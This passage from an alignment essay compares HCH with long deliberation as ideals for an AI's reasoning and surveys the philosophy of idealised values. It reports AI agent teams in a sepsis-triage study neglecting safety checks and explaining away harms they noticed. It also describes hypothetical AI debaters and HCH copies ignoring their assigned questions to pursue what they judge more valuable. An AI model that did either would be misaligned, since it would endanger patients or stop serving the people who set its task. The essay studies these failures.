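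### Copies who take on too much or too little

Shared good intentions can also cause trouble. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Joe Collman considers a judge who is meant to choose the AI debater with the better answer to a question. Suppose the judge always does whatever has the best consequences. A debater who is asked about a minor point of tax law could instead describe a cure for a type of cancer. The judge now has the cure whoever wins, but choosing that debater trains future ones to offer equally valuable information. Good debaters would learn this and largely ignore the questions.

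Collman was more than 99% confident that the problem arises for ideal debaters with a judge of this kind, and 70% confident that it had no trivial fix and couldn't safely be ignored. *Epistemology of HCH* applies the argument to HCH. An altruistic copy that has to prove a small lemma might instead send back something it considers more important, leaving the copy that needed the lemma stuck. A vote wouldn't help, because the other copies would have the same priorities.

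The argument seems weaker for HCH than for debate. A copy can work out that the others will reason as it does, so if it ignores its question, they will probably ignore theirs and the inquiry will fail. It also knows that the person who wrote the question shares its aims and may understand better why the lemma matters. These are good reasons to stick to the task in ordinary cases, but perhaps not when a copy believes it has found something urgent.

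A copy who always sticks to the task creates the opposite danger. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams whose members all ran on the same model. In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which would raise the average cost to at least $1,445.

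The study compared single agents, which did the whole job, with teams in which a manager divided it among eight programmers who couldn't message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so the gap doesn't always grow with ability.

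Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe. When they did notice harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, the only reliable remedy combined written safety requirements for the system with a programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it.

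These agents had the same training, and their goals didn't conflict with one another's, so a shared outlook isn't enough to make a group act as one of its members would alone. But the comparison can't show which balance of cost and safety was right, because those two goals were incompatible.

People also hold back in groups. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could. If five strangers each had an independent 31% chance of going for help, at least one would go 84% of the time, almost as often as a person alone. Five copies in the same position would tend to make the same choice, so the chance that any of them went could be as low as 31%.

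In HCH, no one obviously has both the authority and the knowledge to protect the whole inquiry. The person at the top has the authority but sees only the answers that reach them, while a copy far down the tree may see the problem but not know what the answer is for. A supervisor copy could have both if it had time to understand the work. Every copy could also receive a short statement of what the inquiry must not get wrong, but a mistake in that statement would reach all of them.

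## What makes one idealised reasoner better than another?

Anyone who says that the copies share a mistake, or that a lone thinker has drifted into one, needs a standard to check the answers against. Some questions have one. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. Someone could give a thousand of these positions to a lone thinker and a tree of copies, and count the right answers. If the thinker gets 940 right and the tree gets 970, the tree is better at such positions. In physics, experiments provide the standard. These standards are independent of both procedures, because the facts stay the same whatever either one concludes.

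With an independent score, people can at least agree on what counts as a mistake, but they still have to decide how much each mistake matters. A procedure that is right 99% of the time may be worse than one that is right 95% of the time if its rare mistakes cause dams to fail.

Now suppose Anna asks how much she should value privacy. Long deliberation gives the answer "not at all", and HCH gives the answer "a great deal". On some theories of value, what is good for Anna is whatever she would want after ideal reflection, so the ideal reasoner's answer is right because the ideal reasoner reached it. On these theories, we can't prefer HCH on the grounds that it is right about Anna's values more often, because no answer counts as right until someone has chosen the ideal.

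In the comments on *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith separates three views of how values relate to ideal reflection. The first is that values are independent of what anyone thinks and ideal reflection always finds them. Any two ideal procedures would then agree, so a person could use either. The second is that values are independent but ideal reflection may miss them, so one procedure could be better than another without anyone being able to tell. The third is that reflection determines what is valuable, and only this view leaves no independent standard for comparing procedures.

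### Three ways to judge HCH

People who disagree about whether HCH is a good ideal may be judging different things. *Epistemology of HCH* offers three readings of HCH, and "better" means something different in each.

HCH can be treated as a philosophical abstraction, an attempt to make the vague idea of enlightened judgment precise. There are no real examples of enlightened judgment to check it against, but people have intuitions about what such judgment should be like. For instance, it should draw on many perspectives and change only when new information comes in. Shimi suggests treating these intuitions roughly as scientists treat data. The better abstraction is then the simpler one that fits the intuitions that matter most for its purpose, which is to get an AI system to give people the answers they truly want.

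Both procedures have a weakness by this test. A lone thinker who changes their mind about privacy between year 500 and year 900, without learning any new facts, violates the second intuition. HCH fits badly with the first because it takes all its perspectives from one person on one morning.

HCH can also serve as an intermediary alignment scheme, a target for engineers to approximate. Researchers who treat it this way assume that HCH gives the answers people want, and ask how closely developers could approximate it and what that would require. Shimi places Ought's experiments in this category, so it would be unfair to fault them for not showing that HCH's answers serve anyone's values. HCH is a much better target than long deliberation, because developers can observe someone thinking for a day.

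Finally, HCH can be a model of computation. Researchers replace the human with an idealised computer and ask which problems the arrangement can solve and in how many steps. Hubinger's proof about enormous computations and Demski's comparison with logical induction both fit this reading. Here the two procedures may be equally powerful, because each can carry out any computation with unlimited resources.

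Someone can therefore consistently believe that HCH is the better engineering target, that the two models have equal computational power, and that long deliberation comes closer to enlightened judgment. Only the third claim is relevant to what Anna should think about privacy.

### Why improve the reasoner at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argued that people who think our responses determine what is valuable have trouble explaining why they idealise those responses. Someone who uses a watch to tell the time has good reason to keep its battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a working watch is a better guide to it. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a stopped watch would be as accurate as any other. Likewise, if a person's desires determine what is good for them, it is unclear why anyone should idealise those desires first.

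One answer is that idealised desires give more plausible results. For example, they avoid the conclusion that drinking bleach is good for someone who mistakes it for water. Enoch replied that many theories could match the plausible results, so a theory needs further support. Another answer appeals to ordinary practice, since people often try to imagine an option more fully before deciding whether it would be good for them. Enoch thought they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He accepted that his objection has less force against theorists who openly aim to revise the ordinary idea of value.

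Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offered a reason that Enoch had not considered. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They do this only to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and they don't need to know which will win or believe that people ought to like one more than another. Sobel thinks that full information likewise gives people an accurate impression of their options in larger choices. If someone wants to be famous but has a false idea of what fame is like, then in a sense they don't really want fame. The independent facts to get right are about what the options are like, not about which option is good.

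Sobel added that anyone rigging a theory to give convenient answers would be unlikely to choose this one, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch stood by his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked the different roles that idealisation can play in these theories.

If Sobel is right, one way to rank ideal reasoners is by how accurately they grasp the options. Suppose Anna wonders whether to move back to her home village. Someone who deliberates for a thousand years could spend 30 of them living in a simulation of the village, whereas a copy in HCH has a day and some written reports. But long experience can also get in the way. Sobel argued in earlier work that someone who has had many first kisses can't find out what another would be like for a person who has never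 kissed anyone. He accepts that this reason for favouring an idealisation weakens to the extent that the idealisation can't give an accurate impression of the options.

An accurate impression may also leave Anna undecided. If she learns that village life would be both peaceful and dull, she still has to decide how much each matters to her.

### Carlsmith's search for a privileged ideal

Carlsmith asks whether any form of idealisation could settle such questions with authority. He compares people with a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot in its design. Engineers could make this robot far more intelligent and check that the contents of the slot stayed the same. But they wouldn't need to idealise the robot to learn what it values, because they could read the slot. People have only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, which idealisation is supposed to turn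 into definite values. So nobody can require the process to preserve Anna's values, because on this view they are whatever it produces.

Many processes, including brainwashing, would produce definite values. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. He would be happy with a world of frolicking puppies, but the idealised version insists that this would be a ridiculous mistake. It may have seen something precious, or it may have become an alien whose wishes he has no reason to follow. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which processes deserve trust.

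One approach is to look for a process that is best whatever anyone thinks of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn. But if facts alone can't tell people what to want, having all the facts won't help. Anna would still have to choose between a simple principle and a strong intuition that conflicts with it. She could favour simplicity, as physicists do, but the success of simple theories in physics is no reason to expect her values to be simple. Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. Any creature that could take in so much would have little in common with the ant, and a fully informed human may have just as little in common with the original person.

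Another option is to use whichever process Anna actually favours. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about privacy. Even if she had a settled view, it is unclear why her opinions about method should overrule everything else she cares about. This option also implies that she could never be mistaken about method, although people seem to make such mistakes. For example, someone might favour a process that fixes their beliefs for ever before they have learned much.

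The remaining option is to ask which process Anna would favour after ideal reflection. This is circular, because it leaves ideal reflection undefined. She could accept any process that leads her to endorse it, but this condition is too easy to meet. Brainwashing that made her care only about paperclips could also make her glad that it had happened.

Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting rule by a vote. Suppose nine idealised versions of Anna rank three lives.

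| Number of Annas | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Surgeon | Village | Monastery |
| 3 | Monastery | Village | Surgeon |
| 2 | Village | Monastery | Surgeon |

If the life with the most first choices wins, Anna becomes a surgeon. If the life with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters switch to their second choice, the monastery beats surgery by five votes to four. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the village wins with 11 points, against eight for each of the others. If the nine Annas then vote on which rule to use, each ranking the rules by how much she likes their results, each rule wins when it is used to count the votes. All three rules therefore pass the test of self-endorsement, although they select different lives for Anna.

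Considered judgment faces the same problem, since even Christiano's virus is a fixed point.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith tries defining his values as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies may take a step in their reasoning only if ten more copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then wonders why he shouldn't have a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checking. If the first ten copies take 100 steps, they do 10,000 years of thinking and their checkers do a million. If each group of checkers also takes 100 steps, and ten more copies check each of those, the new layer adds 100 million years.

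Both models of ideal reasoning have limits, such as the number of years in long deliberation and the time each copy has in HCH. Nobody has to run the process, so the resources it would need aren't the problem. But if its output defines Carlsmith's values, every limit looks arbitrary, because a larger process might have caught a mistake that this one missed. Someone who only wants better advice than they could give themselves can stop at any point.

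### Different routes to different answers

These limits would matter less if extra thought eventually stopped changing the answer. But even a thinker who settles on one answer might have settled on another after meeting the same arguments in a different order. Carlsmith compares this path dependence to ordinary life, where someone may fall in love with an admirer of the Stoics, move to another state with them, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians.

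The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of a process that settles down, but in different places on different runs. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Eventually the share of red balls hardly changes, but it may settle near 20% in one run and near 80% in another, and every final share is equally likely. Reflection might work like this if each argument Anna accepts in favour of solitude makes her more likely to notice the next one. Two runs from the same starting point would then have a 50% chance of ending up on opposite sides. Christiano would let deliberation continue until more thinking would change little, but a single run that passed this test wouldn't show where the others would have ended.

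Nobody knows how far real reflection resembles the urn. Carlsmith thinks this is an empirical question and guesses that a person's conclusions would depend a fair amount on where they started.

crazy88 and the co-author distinguish an idealised person, who simply has certain perfections, from an extrapolated person, who results from a process that starts with the actual person. Both long deliberation and HCH extrapolate, so path dependence can affect both. A copy in HCH has only a day in which to go down an unusual path. But the path that led Anna to the morning of copying affects every copy, and HCH might give another answer if someone had copied her ten years later.

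Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that the adviser may disagree with itself at different times, which raises a similar problem within a single run. crazy88 and the co-author point out that combining these verdicts is like comparing the well-being of different people. Suppose that in year 500 Anna's adviser gives solitude 10 points and company 2, and that in year 900 the adviser gives solitude 3 and company 7. Solitude wins by 13 points to 9. But if the later adviser had marked out of 100 instead of 10, giving solitude 30 and company 70, company would win by 72 to 40, even though neither adviser's preferences have changed. To add up the scores, someone has to decide how much a point from one adviser is worth to the other, and the scores don't determine that.

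### Doing without a single ideal

Despite these problems, most reasonable procedures might reach similar conclusions. If long deliberation and HCH both led to the conclusion that Anna should value privacy, she wouldn't need to rank them. Carlsmith thinks that even then she could reject that conclusion. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith responded that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it.

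If the procedures don't converge, Anna can accept that some questions have no definite answer. Some people are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a person has to lose. Similarly, spending her life eating bricks would be a mistake for Anna, because almost none of the selves she might plausibly regard as ideal would want to do it. If those selves are divided about privacy, there may be no fact about which of them is right. This position is reasonable, but it helps Anna less the more her possible selves disagree about a question.

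In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe develops Adam Smith's idea of the impartial spectator to try to build a standard for moral judgment from what people already do. People learn to see themselves as others see them, but discover that real onlookers are often misinformed or have something to gain. Since people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they imagine an onlooker who knows the facts and has no stake. At first this onlooker may share their society's prejudices and weigh only the interests of slaveholders against one another, but an onlooker who could be anyone has no reason to leave out the slaves' interests.

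This approach offers a reply to Enoch, because the idealisation comes from people's own wish to deserve approval. It also requires much less than a brain the size of a galaxy, which seems to favour a reasoner on a human scale, such as a copy who thinks for a day. However, Anna has a stake in the answer when she thinks alone, and every copy of her shares it. So if impartiality makes one reasoner better than another, adding years or copies doesn't provide that advantage.

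Christiano agreed with Carlsmith that "what an idealised version of me would judge good" doesn't work as a definition of goodness. He still considers it a useful heuristic for people who are too busy avoiding catastrophe to work out what is good directly, as long as they can describe a better-placed self whom they would trust more. Another commenter asked whether the theory might be a placeholder. Defining mathematical truth as whatever an ideal version of oneself would believe would be odd today, but it might have helped people when they understood mathematics less.

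Idealisation doesn't lead to a regress when it is used as a heuristic, because Anna only has to find someone whose answer she would trust more than her own. Her choice could vary with the question. She might ask HCH whether a contract is safe, since copies can check each clause, and ask a lone thinker about a theory that takes 50 years to learn.

### Whether better reasoning would overturn the answer

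The philosopher David Chalmers discusses ideal reflection without assuming that there is a best thinker, because for every possible thinker there may be a more sophisticated one. He was asking whether people can learn what is possible from what they can conceive. The difficulty is that people can conceive of things that turn out to be contradictory. Before anyone has proved a theorem, for example, it may seem conceivable that the theorem is false. Chalmers therefore counts a statement as ideally conceivable only if some possible thinker finds it conceivable, with a justification that no better reasoning would overturn.

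A conclusion might survive every improvement in reasoning after a certain point, even if the improvements never end, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … approaches 1 even though it has no last term. If so, Carlsmith's last layer of checking would be unnecessary.

Chalmers doesn't give a full account of better reasoning, and suspects that any attempt would be incomplete. But he rules out defining it, even in part, as reasoning that is more accurate about what is possible, because the claim that ideal reasoning is a good guide to what is possible would then be trivial.

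Martínez, in *Ideal Negative Conceivability and the Halting Problem*, argues that this condition is hard to meet even in mathematics. A natural way to define a reasoner with unlimited time and memory precisely is to treat it as a computer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. An ideal reasoner defined as a computer would therefore fail to detect that some statements of the form "this program eventually stops" are false.

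More powerful imaginary machines have the same problem. One takes half as long for each step as for the step before, so it can finish infinitely many steps in twice the time the first step took. Another consists of infinitely many computers working in parallel, rather like HCH with infinitely many copies. Both can determine whether any ordinary program stops, but neither can do this for every machine of its own kind.

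Martínez shows that it would be empty to define the ideal reasoner instead as whatever gives the right answers. If one machine always answers yes, another always answers no, and someone sends each question to the machine that will answer it correctly, the two machines together never make a mistake, but the sender must already know the answers. Martínez concludes that defenders of ideal reasoners need to explain what else makes a reasoner ideal. If reflection constitutes value, they can't appeal to right answers even in this empty way, because there are none to appeal to until they have said what ideal reflection is.

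Suppose Anna uses Chalmers's test to choose between the two verdicts on privacy. She has to decide what counts as better reasoning, and in doing so she chooses between the procedures. If better reasoning means longer reasoning by a mind that can hold more of the question at once, the lone thinker can overturn HCH's verdict. But HCH can overturn the lone thinker's verdict if better reasoning means reasoning in steps that others can check, by minds that still resemble Anna as she was when she asked.

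The test can still rule out some answers. Both sides can accept that a conclusion fails if it depends on an arithmetic error, a false belief about the world or a false memory. Anna could therefore use each procedure to check the other's work for such faults. Copies could search the lone thinker's notes for a mistake made in year 300, and the lone thinker could look for evidence spread across so many copies that none of them saw its importance. If only one verdict turns out to depend on a fault, Anna can discard it without deciding which procedure is the true ideal. If neither does, then on Carlsmith's view it is up to her which to follow.
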